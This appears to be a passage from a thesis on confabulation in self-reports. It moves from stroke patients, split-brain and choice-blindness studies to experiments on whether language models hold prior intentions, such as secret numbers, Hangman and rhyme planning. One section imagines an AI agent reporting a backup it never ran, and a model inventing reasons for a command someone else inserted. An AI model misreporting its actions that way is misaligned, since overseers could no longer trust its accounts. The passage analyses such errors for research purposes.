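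If someone keeps questioning them, patients who deny paralysis may make up stories to explain why an arm isn't moving. One man told Berti that his arm was hers. She showed him that she had only two hands, and he replied, "You have three wrists. You should have three hands."

The leading explanations of why patients deny paralysis start from how the brain normally tracks movement. It sends a command to the muscles and uses a copy of the command to predict what the movement will feel like. It then compares the prediction with signals from the body, and the person notices a problem if the mismatch is large enough. Jenkinson and Fotopoulou, in *Motor awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia*, explain that awareness of a movement normally relies mainly on the prediction. Even healthy people fail to notice small differences between the movement they planned and the one they made.

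This process could break down in several places. Kenneth Heilman proposed that patients don't form an intention to move, so they predict no movement and aren't surprised when the arm stays still. Chris Frith and colleagues proposed that patients do intend and predict the movement, but lack the feedback that would contradict the prediction. Berti's group located the damage in the comparison. Heilman's account doesn't easily explain why some patients feel that they have moved, since on his view they never expected to.

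Muscle recordings have given mixed evidence. As Heilman's account predicts, a patient in a 1994 study who was asked to squeeze with his paralysed hand tensed neither of the chest muscles that normally contract during such an effort. But he apparently could squeeze a little with that hand, so he may not have been a clear case of anosognosia. When Berti's group later asked a patient to reach with her paralysed arm, a muscle in the upper back tensed on the paralysed side, as it did in a healthy person.

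Jenkinson and colleagues tested whether patients can still plan movements of the paralysed arm. They asked participants how they would grasp a wooden handle at various angles, then compared each answer with the participant's actual grip. Because the paralysed hand couldn't grasp the handle, they compared answers about that hand with the mirror image of the good hand's grip. Eight patients with anosognosia predicted the grip correctly about 80% of the time, no worse than ten patients who knew they were paralysed, although healthy people did better than both groups.

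Patients' good hands provide more direct evidence. When healthy people draw lines with one hand and circles with the other, the lines bulge into ovals. *Bimanual coupling paradigm as an effective tool to investigate productive behaviors* discusses research in which patients with anosognosia drew lines with their good hand while trying to draw circles with the paralysed one. Their lines bulged in the same way, while those of patients who knew they were paralysed did not. It is hard to see how this could happen unless the patients with anosognosia were really planning the circles.

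### The rubber hand experiment

Patients may plan a movement without using the plan when they say whether they moved. Fotopoulou, Tsakiris and colleagues (2008), in *The role of motor intention in motor awareness*, tested whether they use it in eight stroke patients who were paralysed on the left, four of whom had anosognosia. The patients took a lifelike rubber hand to be their own left hand. In some trials the experimenters told the patient to move the hand, in others they said that an experimenter would move it, and in others the patient expected no movement. The experimenters then asked whether the hand had moved.

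In the crucial trials, the rubber hand stayed still. Patients with anosognosia were more likely to claim that it had moved when they had tried to move it themselves. When they had expected somebody else to move it, they readily admitted that it hadn't moved. The other four patients did not claim that it had moved, whatever they had intended.

Many patients with anosognosia also have neglect, a tendency to ignore everything on the left. But neglect can't explain this result, because the patients could see that the hand was still when they had not tried to move it. They also had no general inability to notice failed expectations, since their mistake depended on intending to move the hand themselves.

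Eight patients is a small sample, and the experimenters inferred the intention from their own instructions without measuring it. A patient who remembered the instruction might have assumed that they had carried it out. But the other four patients heard the same instruction and did not assume this, and the drawing task gives independent evidence of a real plan. Together, the experiments make a fairly good case that the false report draws on an intention, but neither isolates the intention from everything else the patient knew.

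To find out which damage causes denial of paralysis, Berti's group compared brain scans of 30 stroke patients paralysed on the left. Twelve had neglect without denial, 17 had both, and one had denial alone. Berti and Pia (2005), in *Shared Cortical Anatomy for Motor Awareness and Motor Control*, link denial to damage in areas that help to programme movements, particularly premotor areas 6 and 44, and in motor area 4 and the somatosensory cortex. A neighbouring region that is active when people imagine moving was less affected or intact. They suggest that the brain may monitor an action with some of the same circuits that produce it.

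A faulty comparison explains why a patient says "I just moved my arm", but not why the patient still believes this after falling out of bed. Pacella and colleagues compared 95 patients with anosognosia and 79 who knew they were paralysed. Damage to the premotor system alone did not account for the denial. The best predictor was combined damage to the premotor system, the limbic system (which is involved in emotion and memory) and a network that directs attention to important events. The researchers conclude that patients also fail to update their beliefs about themselves.

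Awareness can also depend on how somebody asks. Some patients who say they can walk normally answer correctly when a doctor asks how well the doctor could walk in the same condition. Some deny the paralysis but stay in bed. One severely affected patient recovered her awareness suddenly and permanently after watching a video of herself failing to move her arm. Jenkinson and Fotopoulou suggest this worked partly because she wasn't trying to move as she watched, so no intention competed with what she saw. She later said she had kept hoping she could move, so an emotional explanation is also possible. *Systematic Review of the Treatment of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia in Stroke* finds improvement from video feedback in other studies, though some treatments helped only briefly or hardly at all.

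### Producing an intention with an electrode

Desmurget and colleagues (2009), in *Movement Intention After Parietal Cortex Stimulation in Humans*, controlled the supposed intention by electrically stimulating the brains of seven patients who were awake during surgery. Stimulating the right inferior parietal region, towards the back of the brain, gave patients a strong desire to move the left hand, arm or foot. Stimulating the same region on the left made them want to move their lips or talk. With a stronger current, patients believed they had moved, but recordings showed no muscle activity.

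*Electrical stimulation produces feelings of free will* (Yong, 2009) quotes one patient after the stronger current: "I moved my mouth. I talked. What did I say?" The patients used words such as "desire" and "wanting to" without prompting. Stimulating the premotor cortex, further forward, had the reverse effect. Patients moved their mouths or limbs but firmly denied doing so.

The patients' reports of wanting to move appear to be grounded, because stimulation produced the desire and the patients then reported it. Their reports of having moved were not grounded in movement, since they reported moving when they had not and did not report it when their limbs did move. The same person can therefore report reliably on wanting to do something but not on having done it.

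The sample is again small. *Illusory Sensation of Movement Induced by Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation* notes that only four of the patients received parietal stimulation and that one had a tumour near the site, which might have changed the brain's organization. Its own magnetic stimulation of a parietal area produced no sensation of movement, but the location and duration differed from those used in the patients.

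These findings bear on an old disagreement about how people come to feel that they cause their actions. One view is that they work it out afterwards, much as in the interpreter hypothesis. Another is that the feeling arises while the brain prepares the movement, and Jenkinson and Fotopoulou think that anosognosia supports this. Both views could be right, because the experiments test different things. Preparing a movement can make people aware that they are about to point, or make them believe that they have pointed, without making them aware of why they are pointing at a shovel.

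### Three patterns of failure

In choice blindness, people explain the outcome they were given as if they had intended it. The man who praised the earrings was describing the photograph in his hand, not the one he had chosen. A model would be making the same mistake if someone else typed a delete command into its turn and it gave its reasons for issuing the command.

The split-brain patient was right that he had pointed at the shovel, but he had no access to the cause of that action, so he inferred a reason from the action itself. An agent would be doing the same if it deleted a file out of a habit from training and then inferred a sensible reason from the transcript.

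Patients who deny their paralysis (anosognosia) report the action they intended, even though they didn't perform it. An AI agent would make a similar mistake if it planned to back up a folder, never ran the backup, and reported that it had.

Which of these has gone wrong determines what evidence can expose the error. A log of actions would show that the agent never made the backup, though its false report might still be a good guide to what it had meant to do. For the model with the planted command, the same log would reinforce the mistake, because it would show the command in the model's own turn. Exposing that mistake takes evidence of what the model was inclined to do beforehand. In the split-brain case, even a perfect record of what the patient did would not have shown that his story about the shed was false. Gazzaniga and LeDoux knew it was wrong because they had chosen what to show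 the right hemisphere.

The comparison with patients has limits. Anosognosia follows damage to a system that normally checks movements against predictions. A model has no such damage and may never have learned to compare its plans with its actions, so we have no reason to expect its errors to occur where a stroke patient's would. A model also usually has a transcript of what it did, while patients have no such record unless someone films them. An agent that rereads its transcript can discover, for example, that a backup never ran, and it has no paralysed arm or frightening diagnosis to make it resist the evidence.

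But a transcript can also make an invented reason more convincing, by supplying details for it to fit. The split-brain analogy is also weak because surgery cut the main connection between the patient's speech and the hemisphere that saw the snow, whereas a model can normally still access its cached states from just before an action.

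## How much do healthy people know about why they acted?

By the 1970s, social psychologists had grounds to doubt that healthy people give the right reasons for what they do, even though nothing in a healthy brain cuts off the parts that talk from the parts that choose. When asked after an experiment why they had behaved as they did, participants rarely mentioned whatever the experiment had shown to matter. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) gathered this evidence in *Telling More Than We Can Know* and added some small studies of their own. They concluded that people may have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes, such as judging, choosing and solving problems. In 2006, Johansson and colleagues described the article as perhaps the most cited in the recent history of consciousness studies, though they knew of no research programme continuing its work.

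### Four identical pairs of stockings

In the best-known of these studies, Nisbett and Wilson posed as consumer researchers, laid out four pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality, and why. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewer asked directly whether it could have made a difference, nearly everyone said no.

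The researchers found this effect by accident, after failing to influence people's choices with smells. They suggest that people may have carried over a habit of shopping around, in which they hold off choosing an early item until they have seen the later ones.

Suppose a shopper says she chose the right-hand pair because it was sheerer. All four pairs were equally sheer, so this can't be the whole explanation. But the pair may have seemed sheerer to her, in which case she has reported her judgement correctly and is ignorant only of what produced it.

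In another study, students memorized word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name a detergent. Across eight such tests, the word pairs raised the rate of the expected answer (here, Tide) from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answer. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it.

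People also reported being influenced by things that had no effect. Students read a passage from John Updike's *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib, but leaving it out made no detectable difference to how moving readers found the passage. Yet 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact.

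Nisbett and Wilson deliberately looked for situations in which people would be wrong about why they acted, so we can't infer from their studies how often people are wrong in daily life. They admit they weren't very good at finding such situations. Most of the things they expected to influence people had no effect, and many they expected to have no effect did influence people.

### Outsiders gave the same answers

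Nisbett and Nancy Bellows asked women to read the file of a woman applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. The files differed in whether they said she was attractive, had superb academic credentials, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, or had been in a serious car accident. Some readers also expected to meet her. The readers rated the applicant in four ways and said how each factor had influenced each rating. The researchers could work out the real influence of each factor by comparing the ratings of people who had read different versions.

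They also asked a group of observers, who saw no file, questions such as how knowing that someone was attractive would affect how much they liked her. The table gives the correlations, where 1 means that two sets of answers rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated.

| Judgement of the applicant | Readers' explanations and observers' guesses | Readers' explanations and real influences |
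|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The match between readers and observers is the core of Nisbett and Wilson's argument. The readers' mistakes alone would not rule out the possibility that they were misreading a real memory of how they made up their minds. But in that case, their mistakes should have differed from those of people who had never seen the file. Both groups made much the same mistakes, so the simplest explanation is that they were answering from general beliefs about what makes people like someone or think her sympathetic.

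The readers identified almost perfectly what had influenced their judgements of intelligence, but so did the observers (0.98), because everyone knows that good grades make a person look clever. Nisbett and Wilson therefore propose that a correct report should count as awareness only if it is more accurate than one an observer could give from a general description. Song and colleagues' test for introspection in language models uses a similar comparison.

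Nisbett and Wilson give the example of a man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there. He may simply have asked himself why people enjoy parties, then checked that his six worst enemies weren't there. An outsider couldn't have made that check, but it doesn't show what caused the man's enjoyment.

### Objections to the argument

Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller replied in 1978 that several of the studies had used the wrong statistical tests. When they reanalysed the job-application data, they found clear evidence that the readers had some access to their own mental processes. They also complained that Nisbett and Wilson had stated their claim in a way that no result could refute. Their worry is understandable, since a wrong report counts as evidence against access while a correct one can be dismissed as a lucky guess.

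The table's group averages can hide what individuals know. If the spilled coffee endears the applicant to half the readers and puts off the other half, and every reader correctly reports their own reaction, the average influence and the average report will both be about zero. The averages won't show that every reader was right. Each correlation is also based on only five factors, so a correlation of 0.14 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.85 to 0.91.

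*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) also argues that the test is confounded if similarity between participants and observers counts as evidence against access. An observer might guess well because she has noticed how attractive people affect her, and a participant who remembered her own reasoning would then agree with her. So the match doesn't prove that the readers lacked access. At most, it means the researchers learned nothing from the readers' explanations that they couldn't have learned by asking someone else. Even that would be a serious problem for anyone deciding how much weight to give an explanation.

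Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, attribute much of the inaccuracy in people's explanations of their actions to the questions they were asked. In their model, people can report what they are attending to, because it is in short-term memory, and can later report what they can retrieve. If they are asked about something they never attended to, they have to infer an answer. In an earlier experiment, Nisbett had asked participants why they took more electric shock than average. They could not remember a reason, because they had not compared themselves with the average while taking the shocks.

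Likewise, to know that the position of the stockings made the difference in her choice, a shopper would have to know what she would have picked if the pairs had been in another order. She could remember every thought she had at the table and still not know this.

Ericsson and Simon trust reports more when people give them during the task. In one experiment they discuss, participants stated a rule for sorting cards as they went along, and they put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. In another, the reasons people gave were consistent with where they put the card on all but 2 of 1,962 trials. These tasks suit verbal reports unusually well, since people can sort cards by following a rule in words, and they may not choose a face or a friend that way.

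Talking during a task can also change how people do it. Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, had 24 students do four kinds of problem either silently or while thinking aloud. Thinking aloud raised accuracy by 20 percentage points when students chose between two gambles, and lowered it by 14 points when they added three-digit numbers in their heads. Reports that students gave immediately after solving a problem showed substantial forgetting or fabrication in all four tasks. The researchers judged this partly by comparing those reports with the think-aloud reports, which are also imperfect. Still, people seem to start filling gaps in their memory within seconds.

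### Knowing what you considered

The two camps agree more than they appear to. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know a great deal about themselves that others don't, including their feelings, evaluations and plans, and what they are paying attention to. They even say that a person may know whether they were pursuing a particular intention, and so may explain their behaviour better than an observer could. Ericsson and Simon point out that their own model treats this kind of information as reportable.

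Nisbett and Wilson deny that people have access to the process that turns these contents into a judgement or an action. They describe an acquaintance who had just recalled his mother's maiden name and was sure he knew how. He said he had first thought of his uncle's surname, which was the same. He was probably reporting a real step in the process, but he hadn't explained how he recalled his uncle's name.

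A person can know what they considered without knowing how it affected their decision. Someone who turns down a job may correctly remember thinking about the salary, the commute and the manager's manner. Saying that the commute decided it is a further judgement, which general beliefs about why people turn down jobs can influence.

### Feeling that one intended something

The feeling of having caused an action intentionally may come from an inference. Wegner and Wheatley, in *Apparent Mental Causation* (1999), argue that people get this feeling when a thought comes just before an action, the thought fits the action, and there is no other obvious cause. Nahmias (2005) explains that, in this theory, the inference is unconscious, so the person is aware only of the feeling it produces.

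In their experiment, 51 students each sat opposite a confederate posing as another participant. The two rested their fingertips on a small board mounted on a computer mouse and moved a cursor in slow circles over a picture of about 50 small objects, such as a plastic dinosaur, a swan and a car. Every 30 seconds or so they stopped, and each privately marked a line running from "I allowed the stop to happen" (0) to "I intended to make the stop" (100). The students also heard words through headphones, supposedly as a mild distraction.

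On four trials, the confederate followed secret instructions to steer the cursor to an object and stop there. The student heard the object's name 30, 5 or 1 seconds before the stop, or 1 second after it. On average, students rated how much they had intended these forced stops at 52, compared with 56 for stops that the confederate had left to them. They rated forced stops as more intentional when they heard the name 1 or 5 seconds beforehand than at the other two times. Wegner and Wheatley conclude that people can feel they intended an action that someone else performed, if they were thinking about it at the right moment.

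The evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests. The confederate often failed to force the stop, which left only 27 to 40 usable ratings for each timing, and only eight students had usable ratings for all four timings. A score of 52 is also about halfway between allowing a stop and intending it, so it doesn't show that students confidently claimed to have made the stop.

Reimer, in *Against the Illusory Will Hypothesis* (2020), objects that the two people were moving the board together, so the students may have contributed to the forced stops. They may also have thought the question was about how much their hand had pushed. Wegner and Wheatley had tried to rule out a contribution by checking the free trials, where the cursor did not stop significantly closer to an object when students had heard its name (7.60 centimetres away on average, against 7.83 when they had not). But a student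 who would not steer to the swan alone might still go along with a push towards it. Students said afterwards that they had often searched the picture for the objects they heard named. If they saw the cursor heading for one and helped it along, they were right to report that they had partly intended the stop.

Later studies did not use the shared board. In *Everyday magical powers* (2006), people were more likely to believe they had harmed someone with a voodoo hex if the researchers had first led them to think badly of the victim. Spectators who had pictured a basketball player succeeding were more likely to feel they had influenced his shots. But these people were judging whether they had affected an outcome, not whether they had intended an action of their own.

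People can also fail to recognize their own actions. Wegner and Wheatley describe a study in which another person's fingers rested on top of each participant's. Participants tried to sense tiny muscle movements in those fingers and to answer simple yes-or-no questions for the other person, who was a confederate and never heard the questions. Participants answered 87% of the questions correctly, but attributed 37% of the influence on the answers to the confederate.

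The feeling of having intended an action therefore seems to depend partly on circumstantial evidence. Wegner and Wheatley go further and suggest that conscious thoughts merely preview actions whose real causes are unconscious. Their experiment can't establish this, because a feeling that sometimes misidentifies the cause of an action may still be right most of the time. They also accept that the apparent and real causes probably often correspond.

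### Do people interpret themselves as they interpret others?

The philosopher Peter Carruthers offers a general explanation for these errors in *The Opacity of Mind* (2011). He argues that people have a single faculty for understanding minds, which they use on themselves as well as on others. This faculty has direct access to what they see, hear and feel, and to their mental images and inner speech, but it has to infer their beliefs, decisions and intentions from this evidence. People usually understand themselves better than strangers because they have more evidence to interpret.

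This theory fits Nisbett and Wilson's results well, since participants and observers would be using the same faculty and much the same general beliefs. It also fits the card-sorting results, because a person who is silently repeating a rule can hear it in inner speech. That flexibility makes the theory hard to test. A clear counterexample would be someone who knew what they intended without any inner speech, image, feeling or behaviour to infer it from, and it is difficult to show that all of these were absent.

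*The neurocognitive basis of confabulatory introspection* (Vogel, 2024) reports a brain-imaging study in which 57 people chose between faces, were sometimes shown the face they had rejected, and silently explained their choice. When they had not noticed the swap, explaining the face involved more activity than explaining a real choice in several regions used to think about other minds, including the right temporoparietal junction and the medial prefrontal cortex. Frontal regions associated with checking memories and controlling thought were also more active. Explaining a real choice did not appear to involve any additional regions.

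Vogel concludes that true and confabulated explanations rely on the same mechanisms, and that confabulation takes more effort because people have to reconcile what they remember with what they see. The absence of a separate signature for true reports fits Carruthers's theory that people always explain themselves by interpretation. But it isn't obvious on this theory why they would interpret less when the choice was real. Perhaps they could draw on a memory of choosing the face and so had less to interpret, though the scan can't distinguish between these readings.

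The study was still an unpublished manuscript when the thesis appeared. Participants gave their explanations silently, so nobody could check what they were thinking. The brain regions involved have other functions besides understanding minds. The result is harder to reconcile with Gazzaniga's theory of an interpreter in the left hemisphere, since all the extra activity during confabulation was in the right hemisphere.

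### Knowing an action without observing it

Elizabeth Anscombe argues in *Intention* (1957) that a person in the middle of an intentional action knows what she is doing without observing it, and that this knowledge differs in kind from a spectator's. Someone writing a letter, for example, doesn't find out that she is writing by watching her hand.

Her best-known example is a man who goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man buys margarine and the detective writes "butter", the detective's list is wrong. But if the man's own list says "butter", the mistake is in what he bought, not in the list. An intention sets a standard for the action, so a person can fail to do what they intended without having misread their own mind.

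Anscombe's view fits the patients who deny paralysis, who seem to report the movement they meant to make. It is also consistent with the stockings study. The shoppers knew that they were picking out the best pair, and Anscombe never claimed that people know every cause of their actions without observation. The participants who answered questions on a confederate's behalf are a harder case, because they pressed the right keys for reasons that they partly attributed to someone else. Anscombe could reply that they were not intentionally giving their own answers, because they didn't know they were doing so. This reply is consistent, but it limits her claim to actions that people already know they are performing.

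In most of the experiments, people are asked about a choice they have already made rather than about what they are currently doing. People who know what they are doing while they do it may still misremember it afterward, and choice blindness shows how readily they accept a wrong answer about what they chose a few seconds earlier.

In *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), Richard Moran explains why we give people special authority about their own minds even though they make such mistakes. When someone asks whether you intend to take a job, you normally think about the job rather than search your mind for an intention. By answering "yes, because the work is interesting", you make up your mind and take responsibility for the reason. Your answer is partly a commitment that others can hold you to.

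In a 1973 study by Goethals and Reckman, which Nisbett and Wilson describe, high school students gave their opinions on busing children to achieve racial integration. A week or two later, they discussed it in groups of like-minded students, with a well-prepared confederate arguing the other side. Most of those who had supported busing came to oppose it. The researchers then asked the students to recall their original opinions, and reminded them that the researchers had the original forms and could check their answers. On average, the former supporters recalled having been against busing all along.

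These students were sincerely taking a position when they said they opposed busing, and it would have been odd to tell them they were mistaken about that, but they were wrong when they said they had always opposed it. A commitment can settle what a person thinks now and may shape what they do next, but it can't change why they did something last week. The authority Moran describes therefore doesn't extend to explanations of past actions.

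### Why people might rationalize

The psychologist Fiery Cushman argues in *Rationalization Is Rational* (2020) that people benefit from inventing reasons for their actions because it lets them learn from their own behaviour. Much of what people do comes from habit, instinct or social norms, without calculating costs and benefits. These influences can still contain useful information. A habit may have lasted because it worked well, and a norm may reflect what many other people have learned.

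When people rationalize, they work out which beliefs and goals would have made their action sensible, and then adopt them. Suppose a woman always walks home by the longer road because she picked up the habit from her parents. When asked why, she decides that it must be safer at night. She had never reasoned this way before, but if her parents had good grounds for avoiding the short cut, she now has a true belief that she can use to advise a visitor or plan another walk. Cushman calls this a useful fiction, because it misdescribes how she came to act but helps her decide what to do next.

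Choice blindness gives some support to the idea that people adopt the reasons they make up, since people who miss a swap sometimes shift their later preferences. But this is not evidence that rationalizing is useful, because a swapped photograph carries no information about the person's tastes. The same goes for a shopper who decides that the stockings on the right were better made. Cushman's argument works only to the extent that the behaviour was sensible to begin with. The argument also implies that a reason can be a decent guide to how someone will act in future and still be false about why they acted before.

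### When self-reports do better

People tend to be right about what influenced them when they noticed the influence, anyone would find it plausible, and there are few other plausible candidates. In Nisbett and Wilson's example, a stranger walks up to a person and hits him, and the person will correctly explain why he dislikes the stranger. An observer would get this right too, so the person's report is reliable but doesn't show that he has special access to his own mind.

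Timing matters when people report information that only they have. *A comparison of concurrent and retrospective verbal protocol analysis* (2000) found that reports people gave during a decision generally revealed more about the steps involved than reports they gave afterwards. Nisbett and Wilson also expect explanations to become more stereotyped with time, as people forget what was actually there and fill the gaps with what usually matters. But asking quickly is not enough to get an accurate report, since Russo and colleagues' students forgot or made up a lot straight after each problem.

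Concrete questions also help. Ericsson and Simon imagine asking people who have solved a puzzle whether they broke it into smaller goals. A "yes" is weak evidence, because anyone could say it without remembering anything. If the person immediately names particular goals that fit the puzzle and the moves they made, that is much stronger evidence that they remember the steps. An incomplete report can still be right about what it includes, so the absence of a reason is weaker evidence than its presence.

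For the shopper at the stocking table, this would mean asking what she looked at and what she thought of the last pair she picked up, preferably while she was still holding it. Her answers might be quite accurate, but they would not have revealed the effect of position, which the researchers found by counting which pair 52 people chose.

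## Does a language model have an intention before it acts?

A report of an earlier intention can be true only if the intention existed, and in some conversations with a language model we can show that it didn't. A model will usually answer when asked about a choice it never made. When Nisbett and Wilson asked a shopper why she had picked a pair of stockings, they could at least be sure that she had picked one.

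### A secret number nobody chose

Suppose a user tells a chatbot to secretly choose a number between 1 and 10 and reply only "DONE". A few turns later, the user asks which number it chose, and it answers "7". Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, argues that this answer is no evidence that the model had chosen 7, or any number, when it replied "DONE".

A model's internal state depends entirely on the tokens it has processed so far, and chance enters only when the software draws the next token. Suppose a user asks a model to think of a number and later asks what it is. The software always takes the most probable token until the user asks for the number, and only then draws at random. If the user's messages are the same in every run, the model goes through the same states each time until it answers. So if one run ends in "7" and another in "3", the answers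 can't reflect different earlier choices.

The shared state might still favour one number, such as 7. It would then do so in every run, so an answer of "3" would be a false report of that choice. If the most common answer appears in 30% of runs, at most 30% of the answers can be true reports of an earlier choice.

Shkolnikov tested this on two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. He showed them ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly. A script supplied the reply "DONE" and the answers to some yes-or-no questions, so that every run had the same transcript. When he then asked which option the model had chosen, its answers were spread across all ten. But when the instructions also said "Your secret choice for this game is index 8", the models gave option 8 about 99.9% of the probability, which shows that they could retain and report a secret choice when they had one.

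Shkolnikov also let the random draw pick an option and left that answer in the transcript. The models then stuck to it in about 99% of cases, and when he asked why they had chosen it, they gave reasons for that option. If he had supplied a reason in advance, such as that the option was even-numbered, they repeated it. He calls it "deferred commitment" when someone mistakenly treats a later report of a choice, or a later reason for it, as evidence that the choice or reason already existed. People in the choice blindness experiments also explained the outcome they were shown, but they had first chosen something else.

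The same mistake may affect research on whether models keep to their goals. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) had models secretly select one of ten numbers or things and answer questions about it. After each turn, they copied the conversation and, in the copy, asked the model what it had selected. GPT-4o's answer changed on 43% of turns with numbers and 23% with things. Luo and colleagues conclude that the model's hidden goal drifts.

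Shkolnikov found similar changes when his models had no established choice, and almost none when the choice was in the text. The simpler explanation is that there was no goal to drift. Each new question changes the transcript, which changes the answer the model favours. Shkolnikov argues that asking models afterwards can't establish that they represented a hidden target, but he doesn't claim that they never do.

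### Hangman without a word

In Hangman, the host thinks of a word, shows a blank for each letter, and fills in the letters the other player guesses. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) offers a proof that a model can't host the game properly if it can access only the public conversation.

Suppose two words, *s* and *s*′, both fit the conversation so far, and the player guesses a letter that only one of them contains. The rules require a different reply for each word. But the model computes its reply from the conversation and the guess, which are the same in both cases, so its reply probabilities are also the same and can't be right for both words. Baldelli and colleagues conclude that such a model can't both leave the word undetermined in the transcript and answer consistently with a fixed word.

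This conclusion is slightly too strong, because the proof assumes that the secret could have been either word. A host that always plays "planet" could work out again on every turn that its word must be "planet", and never contradict itself. The proof does rule out having different words in mind in two games with identical transcripts.

Models reveal some words more often than others. GPT-OSS-120B revealed "planet" most often, and GPT-OSS-20B revealed "python" most often. But these tendencies did not make them consistent hosts. Baldelli and colleagues ran 50 games with each of four models and split each conversation into several copies after four turns. In one copy they asked the model to reveal its word. In the others they tested five candidates that fitted the game so far, asking whether each was the model's word. A model passed if it said yes only to the word it had revealed.

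| What the model could draw on | Games passed, range across four models |
|---|---|
| The public conversation only | 2–12% |
| Memory systems that retrieve earlier conversation | 0–14% |
| Its private reasoning from earlier turns | 82–98% |
| A short private note, rewritten every turn | 76–100% |

In a second task, the models played a patient whose hidden illness a medical student had to diagnose. Models that saw only the public conversation passed 2–26% of the time. Keeping the private reasoning helped less reliably than in the first task, with scores from 16% to 82%. The lowest score came from Qwen3 32B, which tended to reveal the illness.

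Baldelli and colleagues also played Hangman with commercial chatbots in November 2025. Gemini 3 chose the word "GALAXY" in the reasoning summary it displayed, then showed the player six blanks and said it had a word in mind. When the player asked for an A, the new reasoning gave the word as "JUNGLE", and Gemini replied that there was no A.

Unlike the models that replied "DONE", Gemini apparently chose a word in the first turn, which determined the number of blanks. But chat software of this kind discards private reasoning between turns, so by the second turn only the six blanks remained. If the player had later asked for the original word, Gemini could only have guessed. A model can therefore be unable to report an earlier intention either because it never had one or because the software deleted the reasoning that contained it.

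### Planning a rhyme

Models sometimes represent what they are going to write several words ahead. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025) presents evidence of this from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anthropic researchers gave the model the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". According to Anthropic's summary for general readers, the researchers had guessed that Claude wrote word by word without much forethought.

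The researchers broke the model's activations down into features, patterns that each stand for something recognisable, such as a word or a rhyme. At the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Claude tended to end the line with "habit" instead, and the words before it changed to suit. They also injected "rabbit" or "green" in a sample of 25 poems, and Claude ended the line with the injected word 70% of the time. In the carrot couplet, steering towards "green" worked only at the line break.

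The "rabbit" feature fits the functional definition of a prior intention fairly well. It was active before Claude wrote the word, represented the word, and helped produce both the word and the wording that led up to it. But the researchers found such features in only about half of the poems they examined. Their tools may have missed some, or Claude may not always plan.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count a model as planning only if its activations represent a future word, and that representation both causes the model to produce the word and shapes the text leading up to it. Suppose a model completes "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin". It might represent Austin as soon as it reaches "Texas", and this might cause it to produce "Austin" two words later. But it would have produced "is" anyway, so they don't count this as planning.

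One test case is the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". To choose "an" over "a", the model has to have planned "accountant" already. The smallest Qwen-3 models always chose "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model was right on more than 80% of the examples that needed "an". Suppressing the features for the planned noun made "an" less likely, and strengthening them where a model had failed made "an" more likely. When Qwen-3 models wrote couplets, they often identified a rhyme early but seldom planned the line around it.

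Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, are more optimistic. They steered 23 open models towards a different rhyme at the end of a couplet's first line. This changed the ending of the second line and some of the words before it. For example, without steering, Gemma2 9B followed a line about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Maar, Paperno and colleagues call implicit planning a universal mechanism, present even in models with a billion parameters.

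Part of the disagreement comes from where researchers steered the model. Maar and colleagues steered at either the line break or the last word before it, whichever worked better. Altering the activations at the last word is a bit like giving the model a different first line, so a model that made no plan and only looked back for something to rhyme with would also change its ending.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested the two positions separately. In the largest models of three families, a probe could read information about the coming rhyme at the line break. When they replaced the activations there with those from a couplet with another rhyme, Gemma-3-27B switched to that rhyme up to 63% of the time, but Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B hardly ever did. These two models still relied on the last word of the first line. Ma and Rui used only five pairs of prompts, but the contrast between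 the models was large.

### Settling on a topic

Models may also settle on a topic before they start writing. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) gave eight open prompts, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", to a model trained to follow instructions and to its base model, which had learned only to predict text. They sampled 50 answers to each prompt from each model. For every prompt, the instruction-trained model covered fewer topics, and its most common topic made up a larger share of its answers.

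This makes sense because a base model learns to predict text by many writers, who would pick different foods, while instruction training rewards the model for its own answers, so it can settle on one.

G. and Lindsey then tested what happens when someone else picks the topic. They started the model's answer with a prefill such as "Haggis is", either after the open prompt about food or after a request to describe haggis. They measured the model's uncertainty over the rest of the answer by how spread out its next-token probabilities were. For all eight topics, the instruction-trained model was less certain when the prefill followed the open prompt. The base model was more certain in that case.

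They interpret this as a conflict with a topic the model had already chosen. The uncertainty alone is weak evidence of that, because they also found that unlikely tokens tend to make a model's next predictions less certain. "Haggis" is an unlikely way to start an answer about a food the model likes, whether or not the model has already chosen a different food. Their stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which swapping the cached states of the user's question changed the model's verdict on whether someone had prefilled its answer.

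Shkolnikov's argument applies to these results too. All 50 answers to a prompt start from the same state. If 40 were about pizza and 10 about sushi, the 10 can't have come from an earlier commitment to sushi. In each of those 10, random sampling at some point produced a token that led to sushi. So before the first token, the model has at most a strong tendency towards one topic, and the tendency is the same in every run.

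### A tendency and a choice

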